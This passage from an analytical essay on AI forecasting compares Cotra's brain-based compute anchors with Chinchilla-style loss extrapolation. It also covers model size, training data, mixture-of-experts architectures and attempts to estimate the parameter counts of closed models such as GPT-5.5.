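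That argument is about knowledge per connection, while the puzzle is about learning per example. Training that packs a lot of knowledge into each connection may still learn very little from each example. A chatbot has few connections and an enormous amount of text, and a person has the reverse. Hinton also told AIhub that he was beginning to think the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the backward pass that trains artificial networks. If he is right, there is less reason to expect brains and transformers to need the same ratio of data to connections.

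Nobody has identified a rule that would account for the difference. With the better training methods that Kim and colleagues tested, models learned as much from a fixed amount of text as they would from up to about five times as much text with ordinary training. This shows that ordinary training wastes data, but a factor of five is tiny compared with 800,000.

### What do the genes contribute?

A baby's brain starts with inherited structure rather than random connections. Cotra suggests that evolution may have given babies some grasp of faces, the structure of language, how objects behave and the edges that separate one object from another. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find these starting points, and a count of one person's lifetime experience excludes that history.

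The genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits, or one for every 33,000 synapses, which is far too few to set each synapse. But the genome still holds more than half as many bits as the 10^10 that a person's behaviour conveys in 32 years, so it isn't negligible beside a lifetime of language. A few bits can also greatly reduce the data needed if they describe a good way to learn. For example, the design of a convolutional network takes only a few lines of code, and it means the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately at every position in an image.

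Innate knowledge of particular things can't be the whole explanation, because people also learn to read, program and prove theorems from modest amounts of teaching, and evolution didn't select for any of these skills. If genes account for such learning, they probably do so by building a general learning method, so this explanation overlaps a good deal with the previous one.

### Is the brain too big for its data?

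Another reading is that nothing needs explaining because the brain is badly undertrained by the Chinchilla law. On this reading, it has far more synapses than it can use well given its experience, and a smaller brain would do nearly as well.

Taken literally, the scaling law predicts that people are not very capable. With 2 × 10^14 parameters and 5 × 10^9 tokens, Epoch's refit gives a data term of 0.59 nats and a parameter term of only 0.005. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 35 billion tokens and 1.6 billion parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. People can do many things that GPT-2 can't, so either their other experience contributes far more than the words do or the law doesn't describe people.

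Many people who object to this reading point out that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to transformers trained on text, and that the same constants, or even the same formula, may not apply to a brain. Using the law anyway would require converting synapses to parameters and seconds of life to tokens, and either conversion could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

The evidence is better for the weaker claim that a network can learn well with far more connections than examples. Hinton trained a network with roughly the brain's ratio of connections to examples, which meant about half a billion parameters for 60,000 images, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits. His explanation is that the network quickly stops making errors on the training images, which leaves little to push it towards memorising their quirks. *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI* (Clark, 2017) reports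 another of Hinton's suggestions, that the randomness of spikes discourages memorising and so lets the brain use a much bigger model.

Digits are an easy problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder ones. It does refute the old statistical objection that a system with more parameters than data can't learn anything general, but it doesn't explain why the extra connections would be worth having.

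### Size from one system, data from another

The brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses and receives at most 5 × 10^9 tokens of language. A compute-optimal language model with that many parameters would be trained on 4 × 10^15 tokens. Critics of Cotra's method object that it combines the brain's size with the language model's data requirement, although no existing system has both.

How much this matters depends on why the brain needs so little data:

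- If childhood was expensive, the brain has more synapses than an engineer with plenty of data would want. Cotra's model size is then too high.
- If the brain learns by a better rule, her size could be too low for a transformer, which might need more parameters to do the same work. Developers who found the brain's rule would need far less data than she assumes.
- If most of the data comes through the senses, the brain's size and data may be reasonably well matched. The mismatch would then be mainly between video and text, and a language model might not need to learn most of what the eyes take in.

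Fixing the model's size also means that, oddly, a more efficient training method can make TAI look further away. Hoffmann and colleagues reached a given loss with less compute by using more data per parameter. If the number of parameters is held fixed, more data per parameter means more compute, which is why Jacob Hilton's calculation with an exponent of 1 raised Cotra's compute estimate tenfold. A model of the same size trained on more text would also be more capable, so a forecaster who wanted to hold capability fixed should have made the model smaller.

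Cotra can reasonably argue that developers will be training artificial networks, so the rule for how much data they need has to come from such networks. But the same reasoning applies to size, so the brain's synapse count is relevant only if a transformer needs about that many parameters to do the same work.

### The lifetime anchor

The critics' alternative is to take both quantities from the brain. At Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the computation in a human upbringing is

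10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is only about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It doesn't depend on a parameter count, a scaling law or a definition of a data point. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would give 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

The central values in Cotra's short-horizon estimate multiply to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 200 million times 10^24 FLOP. Her model performs ten times as much computation per subjective second as the brain, which accounts for a factor of ten. The rest of the gap comes from experience, because the model trains for 2 × 10^16 subjective seconds, 20 million times as long as a person takes to reach age 32.

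She includes the figure of 10^24 FLOP in her report as the lifetime anchor, but moves its median up by a factor of about 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, for four reasons:

- Existing models such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five already need far more experience than a person, and they weren't transformative.
- A model that performs ten times the brain's computation takes roughly a hundred times as much compute to train, because it also needs more data.
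- Growing up is more like manufacturing a product than like running it. In Christiano's comparison of technology with nature, human products were 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing cost, a bigger gap than on energy consumption.
- Developers might need extra computation to give a model what babies have at birth, either by trial and error or by letting the model learn it.

She calls the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, and gives the distribution a long tail towards higher values.

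Even with this adjustment, she gives the lifetime anchor only about 5 per cent of the weight, mainly because companies could already afford training runs across much of its range. In 2020 a run a few powers of ten larger than AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP would have cost between $30 million and $1 billion. For the same reason, she cuts the low end of every distribution, ruling out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounting values up to 10^27. This removes about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to around 10^28.

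She also doubts both ways the anchor could be right. The first is that a model far smaller than the brain is enough, with perhaps 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a similar number of parameters, and data points of 1 to 10 seconds. Her formula then gives about 10^23 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. But this requires designs much more efficient than the brain, and she thinks other technologies give no reason to expect them. The second is that the model is as large as the brain, and within two to five years researchers find a way to train it on far less data than current trends imply. She knew of no plausible way to do that.

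The argument from affordability is good evidence that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. It is weaker evidence against the shifted median, because a company may not make a profitable investment if nobody knows it would pay off. It also doesn't refute the objection about mixing two systems, which could be right even if 10^24 FLOP is far too little for a transformer. A developer without the brain's learning method would need more data than a person, but might still need fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

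## How much of the gap between the two compute estimates comes from model size?

Loss extrapolation gives a model with 2 to 4 × 10^15 parameters, compared with 3 × 10^14 for the brain-based method. If the methods differed only in model size, loss extrapolation would give a training compute estimate about ten times higher. In most comparisons its estimate is lower, sometimes by several powers of ten, because the methods differ much more in training data than in model size.

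### One formula for both totals

Cotra measures training data in subjective seconds, while Barnett and Besiroglu measure it in tokens. At human reading speed, one subjective second can stand for five tokens. Cotra's central model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second with 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is 33 FLOP per parameter each second, or 6.7 for each token. In C = 6ND the figure is 6, so both totals have nearly the same form:

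training FLOP = parameters × tokens × FLOP per parameter per token

The match between 6.7 and 6 is partly a coincidence. Cotra's model uses more than three times as much compute per parameter on a forward pass as a dense transformer, but her formula has no separate factor for the backward pass.

The table gives each quantity as a power of ten, so the first three numbers in a row add up to the fourth.

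| | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based, short horizon | 14.5 | 17.0 | 0.8 | 32.3 |
| Brain-based, medium horizon | 14.5 | 20.0 | 0.8 | 35.3 |
| Brain-based, long horizon | 14.5 | 23.0 | 0.8 | 38.3 |
| Loss extrapolation, original fit | 15.6 | 18.3 | 0.8 | 34.7 |
| Loss extrapolation, refit | 15.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 | 32.4 |

The totals in the brain-based rows are products of Cotra's central values, so they are somewhat higher than her reported medians. A different assumed reading speed would shift the two middle columns by equal and opposite amounts and leave the model size and the total unchanged.

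### Which term explains each gap?

The next table subtracts the brain-based figures from the loss-extrapolation figures. A plus sign means that loss extrapolation is higher.

| Horizon and fit | From size | From data | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, original fit | +1.1 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Short, refit | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Medium, original fit | +1.1 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Medium, refit | +0.8 | −3.7 | −2.9 |
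| Long, original fit | +1.1 | −4.7 | −3.6 |
| Long, refit | +0.8 | −6.7 | −5.9 |

Model size explains a large share of the gap only for the short horizon with the original constants, where it contributes nearly half. The rest of the gap there comes from the low data exponent in the original fit. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, one model has nearly seven times as many parameters as the other but a fifth as many training tokens, so the two totals are within 30 per cent of each other.

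For the medium and long horizons, loss extrapolation always gives a lower total even though it assumes a larger model, so the difference in model size narrows the gap. The gap comes from the horizon length.

Loss extrapolation has no term for horizon length, because a language model gets feedback on its prediction after every token. Cotra had heard a similar view in 2020, that learning to predict what comes next accounts for almost all the difficulty of training, and that reaching human-level skill at other tasks then takes very little extra training. She was at first more sympathetic to the view that perhaps 1 or 10 per cent of the data must go to long-horizon skills, such as learning efficiently, and that training these skills would then take most of the compute, but she ended her investigation very uncertain.

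With a horizon of one second, Cotra's data rule gives a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters about 3.2 × 10^15 tokens, and training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a model of that size 3.7 × 10^15 tokens and 6.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Neither estimate is precise enough for us to expect such close agreement, but it suggests that someone who accepts the refit disagrees with Cotra about data almost entirely because of the horizon.

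### Is a tenfold difference in size large?

The difference between the two model sizes is small compared with the uncertainty in either. Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude in each direction for how a transformative model might compare with the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu's model size has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, based on the guesses they collected for the slowdown factor and k-performance.

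The two methods differ less in computation, which is Cotra's starting point, than in parameter count. A dense transformer that reads five tokens a second performs 2 × 10^16 FLOP per subjective second if it has 2 × 10^15 parameters, and 4 × 10^16 if it has 4 × 10^15. These figures are two to four times Cotra's central value of 10^16. The remaining factor of three in parameter count comes from the extra computation she assigns to each parameter.

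### A brain-scale model under the scaling law

A model with Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on the compute-optimal amount of data, would have a k-performance of about 10,800 tokens under the refit and 8,600 under the original fit, assuming the median slowdown. These lengths equal one and a half to two average scientific papers, while the median target is nearly four papers.

Cotra's brain-scale model therefore misses the central target, but not by much given how uncertain the target is. If we accept the Direct Approach, including its uncertainty, and treat the slowdown factor and the required k as independent, the model has a 39 per cent chance of being good enough under the refit and a 36 per cent chance under the original fit.

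The smaller model also needs less data, so training compute falls by a larger factor than model size does. Going from the loss-extrapolation size to 3 × 10^14 parameters reduces training compute by a factor of 40 under the refit, from 2.6 × 10^32 to 6.6 × 10^30 FLOP, and by a factor of about 300 under the original fit.

Cotra's short-horizon budget, 2 × 10^32 FLOP, is enough to train the model on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data. If the model trained on 10^17 tokens of fresh text, its k under the refit would rise to 16,500. The optimal model for the same budget would have 1.8 × 10^15 parameters, train on 2 × 10^16 tokens and reach a k of 20,000. At this budget, a model one-sixth the optimal size would have a k only a fifth lower.

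### The larger model under Cotra's data rule

The reverse exchange puts the sizes from loss extrapolation into Cotra's formula. If the model still performs 33 FLOP per parameter each subjective second, the results are:

| Parameters | Data points | Short horizon (FLOP) | Medium horizon (FLOP) | Long horizon (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 (Cotra's size) | 6.5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^38 |
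| 2.0 × 10^15 (refit) | 3.0 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^36 | 6 × 10^39 |
| 4.1 × 10^15 (original fit) | 5.3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |

Training compute grows as the 1.8th power of model size, so models with 2 × 10^15 and 4.1 × 10^15 parameters take 30 and 110 times as much compute as Cotra's. Giving both methods the same size doesn't always bring their totals closer together. With 2 × 10^15 parameters, Cotra's short-horizon total is about 24 times the refit's, whereas with her original model size the two almost agree. With 4.1 × 10^15 parameters, her total is a little under half of the original fit's, which removes most of the gap between them.

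Cotra could object that her method first fixes computation at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so a larger parameter count shouldn't raise it. The two larger models would then perform about 5 and 2.4 FLOP per parameter each second, both well within her range of 0.1 to 1,000. Only the data requirement would grow, bringing the short-horizon totals to 9 × 10^32 and 1.7 × 10^33 FLOP.

### Why better training can raise one estimate and lower the other

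The Chinchilla result of 2022 lowers an estimate that starts from performance but raises one that starts from size.

DeepMind used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train Gopher. The refitted law gives two very different answers to what the company should have done instead:

- **Keep the size.** A 280-billion-parameter model should train on 4.8 trillion tokens. This takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 16 times Gopher's compute.
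- **Keep the loss.** A 47-billion-parameter model trained on 890 billion tokens would match Gopher. This takes 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of Gopher's compute.

The 280-billion-parameter model would also be much better than Gopher, with a reducible loss of 0.10 instead of 0.18.

*Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the Direct Approach on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Cotra's method indirect because the method estimates a proxy for performance instead of performance itself. If the proxy stays fixed while training improves, the forecaster is in effect requiring more and more performance.

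A correction to a scaling law can also move both estimates in the same direction. The 2024 refit has a higher data exponent, which lowers the compute estimate whether the forecaster fixes model size or loss.

### The exchange over Chinchilla

This problem came up almost as soon as the Chinchilla paper appeared. On 31 March 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist shared the paper and suggested it had implications for Cotra's report. Jacob Hilton replied with his estimate of a tenfold increase in compute. The factor of ten is 100,000^(1 − 0.8), for a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time. He thought the increase would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relied on the neural-network anchors.

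Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought this should shorten timelines overall, since developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world, unless enough data became hard to find in practice, but pointed out that Cotra's forecast would still get longer because its parameter count is fixed. On this account, her method estimates when developers will be able to train a model that uses a certain amount of compute to run, without accounting for how much better such a model has become.

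Kokotajlo's solution was to lower the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. In the Gopher example, that would mean a sixfold cut in size. But Cotra's method can't be used to calculate the cut, because it bases model size on the brain and sets no target loss for a brain-scale model.

Hilton's factor of ten also overstates the effect at Cotra's central model size, which is only about 1,700 times GPT-3's. If Cotra's rule is right at GPT-3's size and data grow linearly from there, compute rises by a factor of 4.4. Comparing tokens per parameter gives an even smaller correction. With a one-second horizon, her old rule gives a brain-scale model about 11 tokens per parameter. Raising that to 20 would not quite double the compute, and raising it to the refit's 12 would barely change it. nostalgebraist gave another reason to expect a small effect, which is that Cotra's distribution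 for the exponent was broad and already put substantial weight on linear or faster growth.

Hilton replied to Kokotajlo that Chinchilla should shorten timelines only if it was more progress than people had already expected, and he didn't think it was anywhere near several years' worth. Cotra's forecast includes expected progress as a separate term that lowers the compute requirement over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, while the true rate was 200 per cent. Halving the compute for a given loss, as in the Gopher example, equals 2.6 years of progress at 30 per cent a year but only about eight months at 200 per cent. Hilton's view therefore looks more plausible at the 200 per cent rate than at Cotra's 30 per cent.

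### What Cotra changed in 2022

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) accepted Hilton's point about direction. She took Chinchilla to mean that a transformative model would need more data than she had thought.

A reader objected that developers could still use the old split between model size and data, so discovering a better one could only shorten timelines. Another replied that the discovery could lengthen timelines for someone who assumes the brain's split was roughly optimal. The large disadvantages of a long childhood are a reason to doubt that assumption.

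Another commenter argued that capability depends mainly on model size multiplied by training time, so neither size nor data matters much separately. The scaling law supports this near the compute-optimal split, where a sixfold change in size made little difference in the example above, but not further away. Under the refit, a model with 3 × 10^13 parameters could not have a k above about 9,500 tokens, however long it trained.

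Chinchilla was a minor part of Cotra's update. She thought that her reasons for expecting TAI sooner were much stronger than her reasons for expecting it later, and two of them bear on size and data:

- She lowered the bar for a transformative model. It might only need to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, instead of nearly everything a remote worker can do. She expected this to require an "appreciably smaller" model and a shorter horizon, but gave no new parameter count.
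- She put significant weight on simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. Their horizon is about one second, compared with about 32 for her short-horizon anchor.

Shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to one lowers training compute by 1.5 powers of ten. Hilton's full factor of ten would add one power of ten, and the factor of 4.4 at her central size would add about 0.6. The shorter horizon therefore lowers her estimate by more than the Chinchilla correction would raise it, and brings it close to what the refitted law gives for a model of the same size. Overall, the period in which her probability of TAI rises from 10 to 60 per cent moved from about 2032–2064 to about 2026–2050.

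### Differences in what the estimates mean

Epoch AI describes its interactive forecast as most similar to Cotra's, but the compute requirements in the two methods don't measure quite the same thing.

Cotra's totals assume 2020 algorithms, while the Chinchilla law describes models trained with methods from about 2022. Two years of progress would lower her totals by a factor of 1.7 at 30 per cent a year, or 9 at 200 per cent. The larger factor would raise the loss-extrapolation estimate relative to hers by nearly a factor of ten. But some of that progress may be the Chinchilla allocation, so a forecaster who also changes the rule for the amount of training data risks counting it twice.

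Both methods also adjust for the fact that past training runs didn't produce TAI. Cotra removes probability from the low end of her distributions. Barnett and Besiroglu object that removing all probability below the largest run so far, about 10^25 FLOP, would create an implausible jump at that point, since a failure there is also evidence against slightly larger runs succeeding. They instead assume each run has a chance of producing TAI that rises as a power of its compute, and update on the failures. These adjustments raise the estimates of total compute but don't show whether the extra compute would go to parameters or data, so the tables above leave them out.

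The largest mismatch is that Cotra gives a best guess, while Barnett and Besiroglu give a soft upper bound. Applying Epoch AI's rough adjustment for this to the totals in the first table gives 9 × 10^31 FLOP with the original constants and 2 × 10^30 FLOP with the refit. The compute-optimal model then has about 2 × 10^14 parameters under either fit, slightly fewer than Cotra's, so the adjustment removes the whole difference in size.

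## Do the models built since 2020 fit either assumption?

No developer has published a model with close to 10^14 parameters, so the brain-scale assumption is still untested. Developers have also mostly abandoned the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, usually by training on far more text.

### Published sizes and token counts

Most figures in the table come from the developers' reports. The figures for Trinity Large come from *UberWeb*, and the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which measures how many obscure facts language models can reproduce. The last two rows give only sizes.

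| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | all | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
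| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 1.7 billion | all | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
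| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | – | – | – | – |

Most of the extra compute since 2020 has gone into training on more data. Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, because it has 2.3 times as many parameters and was trained on 52 times as many tokens.

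Meta meant its largest Llama model to be roughly compute-optimal. The company's own fixed-budget experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and it trained a model very close to both figures. If Czech and colleagues are right about the flaw in that method, Meta unintentionally trained too small a model on too many tokens, and the best model for the same compute would have had about 640 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or 16 tokens per parameter.

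Cotra's data rule predicts the amount of training data for this model surprisingly well. With a horizon of one second and five tokens a second, 1,700 × P^0.8 gives 16 trillion tokens for 405 billion parameters. Meta chose the number of tokens, so the match shows only that her rule gives about the amount of data that one developer thought sensible. It is also not evidence about the longer horizons that have most of the weight in her forecast.

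DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 190 times fewer parameters than Cotra's central figure of 3 × 10^14, and 125 times fewer than a brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses. Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, already had 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021 but was much less capable than the models of 2026, so total parameter count alone is a poor guide to capability.

### Why developers train small models for longer

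The compute-optimal split minimises the cost of training. But a developer also pays whenever someone uses the model, at about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so a smaller model keeps saving money for as long as it stays in service. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* adds this cost to the calculation. If people will run I tokens through the model over its lifetime, the developer should look for the lowest value of

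6ND + 2NI

that still reaches the desired loss. One per cent more parameters raises both terms, while one per cent more training tokens raises only the first. Extra parameters therefore cost more than extra tokens by a factor of

m = (6ND + 2NI)/(6ND) = 1 + I/(3D)

At the best split, one per cent more parameters must lower the loss by m times as much as one per cent more tokens:

αA/N^α = m × βB/D^β

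If nobody uses the model, I is zero and m is 1, which gives the ordinary compute-optimal condition. If both exponents are one third, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by a factor of m³.

If a model will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, running it takes as much compute as training it. In that case m is 2, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rises from 20 to 160. Compared with the compute-optimal model of the same loss, this model has 42 per cent of the parameters and 3.4 times the training tokens. It takes 42 per cent more compute to train, but about 35 per cent less to train and run combined.

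The same formula gives the amount of use that would justify each ratio in the table. It is about 11 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, whose ratio is 39, and around 1,000 trillion for Qwen3-1.7B. That much use isn't absurd for a small model that anyone can download, though Alibaba presumably had other reasons too, such as making a model that fits on a phone. An analysis from May 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If that continues, developers will have more reason to keep their models small.

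With exponents of one third, no amount of extra training lets a model reach the same loss with less than an eighth of the compute-optimal number of parameters, because the parameter term alone would then exceed the whole reducible loss. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a limit of about a seventh. Longer training could therefore reduce a requirement of 3 × 10^14 parameters to about 4 × 10^13, but not to the 10^12 or so that developers have published.

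### Parameters stored and parameters used

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the router picks eight for each token, while one further expert handles every token. The developer needs enough memory for all the parameters, but each token requires computation only on the ones it uses, called the active parameters.

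This makes the 20-to-1 rule ambiguous, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Kimi K2 was trained on 15 tokens for each parameter it stores and 480 for each one it uses on a given token, so it is slightly undertrained by the first count and heavily overtrained by the second.

Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models therefore need more variables. Among those that Li cites, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) include both total and active size and find that mixture-of-experts models can use memory more efficiently than dense ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025) identify five factors that affect performance: the amount of data, the total size, the active size, the number of active experts, and the share of experts that handle every token. A forecaster deriving a size from a target loss now has to choose values for most of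 these factors first.

Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, found that adding experts while holding the active parameters fixed kept lowering the loss. A model with 48 experts for each one active on a token reached a given loss with 1.69 times less compute than a model with eight for each active one. The saving is useful, but it required six times as many experts per active expert, so a stored parameter seems to lower the loss much less than one used on every token.

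Factual recall seems to track total parameters more closely than active parameters. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li finds that total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variation in factual recall and active parameters 41 per cent. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range limits how much variation active parameters can explain. But a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as many facts as a dense model of 600 billion, and far more than a dense model of 37 billion.

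Mixture-of-experts models cause a bigger problem for Cotra's method, which converts computation into parameters with a ratio she took to be roughly constant within each family of architectures. Her central model performs about 33 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Kimi K2 performs

2 × (32 × 10^9) × 5 / (1.04 × 10^12) ≈ 0.3 FLOP per parameter per subjective second

if it reads five tokens a second. A model with Kimi K2's proportions and Cotra's 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10^16 parameters, a hundred times her central figure. If a developer instead kept her 3 × 10^14 parameters, the model would perform only 9 × 10^13 FLOP per subjective second, about a tenth of her estimate for the brain itself.

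Cotra's range for the ratio, which goes down to 0.1, does allow for such designs. But she treated them as exceptions, and they have become the usual choice for the largest open models. "Brain-scale" therefore needs a qualifier. In stored parameters, Kimi K2 is about 300 times smaller than Cotra's central model, while in computation per subjective second it is about 30,000 times smaller. (The brain's own figure, about 3 FLOP per synapse per second, is ten times Kimi K2's and a tenth of Cotra's, so it doesn't favour either.)

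### Compute outside pre-training

The Chinchilla law describes pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or letting models reason at length before they answer, and developers have also spent a lot of compute on both since about 2024.

At about 10N FLOP per generated token, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training once the model has generated 60 per cent as many tokens as it was pre-trained on. For Kimi K2 that would be about 9 trillion tokens. Cotra's formula can in principle include this phase, since it multiplies computation by experience of any kind, but a method that derives compute from a target loss on human text has no obvious way to include it.

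Reasoning makes a model's size less informative about its abilities, because a small model that writes a long chain of reasoning can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately. There seems to be plenty of room to use more compute for reasoning. Cotra's central estimate implies that a brain performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Kimi K2 performs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a million tokens of reasoning, the length of several long novels, would take less than a fiftieth of the brain's hourly compute.

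Reasoning is a worse substitute for stored knowledge. Li compared 30 models with their reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning raised factual accuracy in 18 of them, and the average gain over all 30 was 2.3 percentage points. The gains were mostly on questions of medium difficulty, with none on the most obscure. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning helps a model find facts it has already stored.

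It also makes heavy use more expensive. If each answer takes ten times as many tokens, I in the formula above is ten times larger, so the best model is smaller and trained for longer.

### Guessing the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their leading models have. People usually infer the number from a model's price and speed, but these also depend on the hardware and on how the company runs the model, so the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, instead tried to infer the number of parameters from how many obscure facts a model can state correctly. A network can store only a few bits per parameter, so that count should indicate the model's size.

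The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, ranging from the capital of Portugal to the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size. A question is in the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. He then tested open models of known size, fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the parameter count, and used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their accuracy.

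The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has 9.7 trillion parameters. This widely circulated number was inferred from a quiz, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis and found two problems that made a large difference. The first was in the scoring. Models lost a point for each wrong answer, so one that guessed a lot could end up with a negative score on a tier. According to the original paper, these scores were left unchanged, but its code had raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. The average score rose from about −0.39 to 0.05 for models under a billion parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.57 for those above 500 billion.

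Raising the small models' scores flattened the line, which exaggerates the estimated sizes of higher-scoring models. With the published scoring, a closed model that scored 0.1 higher than an open one would be estimated to be 4.8 times larger, compared with 2.3 times larger without the adjustment.

The other problem was the questions, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the hard tiers that separate the largest models. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited people. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, with "Greenland" as the expected answer, although there are other Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

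With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't believe this number either. They think it shows that the method is too sensitive to such choices to estimate a closed model's size, though they think the basic idea is sound.

Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions, and uses 93 open models. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion), and describes this as an effective capacity rather than a true count. Three analyses of much the same data have given 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion.

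Even the revised version produces some odd results. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the estimated size by about 16 per cent, so anything that changes how a model answers also changes its estimated size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 17.3 points higher with reasoning turned on, which would multiply its estimated size by 12, though its parameter count is the same. Without reasoning, the estimates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this to the newer versions declining to answer more often, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more, so the estimates for the largest closed models are mostly extrapolation.

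The sizes of the leading closed models of early 2026 can be estimated only roughly. They probably had between several hundred billion and 15 trillion parameters. Less is known about their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is the highest option on the form. If the model had 4.7 trillion parameters, that would be at least 2 tokens per parameter.

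### Do capable small models refute the brain-scale requirement?

On these estimates, GPT-5.5 has 20 to 200 times fewer parameters than Cotra's central model, but it still does a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores of 82.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests multi-step work at a computer's command line, and 58.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real problems from software projects. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Li puts at very roughly 1.6 trillion parameters, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

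No AI system has met Cotra's standard for "transformative", which is much higher than doing a skilled person's work for a day in a field where a program can check the results. If that lower standard were enough, these scores would be strong evidence that a brain-scale model isn't necessary. Cotra also expected short-horizon models to automate a good deal of work without being transformative, so success at coding is compatible with her view.

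The lower bar she adopted in 2022, automating most machine-learning research and engineering, is closer to what these tests measure. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting from a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. If today's models can reach that level with better training, 3 × 10^14 parameters is too high an estimate. But long projects may need a different ability, such as learning a new job as quickly as a person does, and that ability may require a much larger model. The existing models don't settle whether it does, because they got their skills from trillions of tokens.

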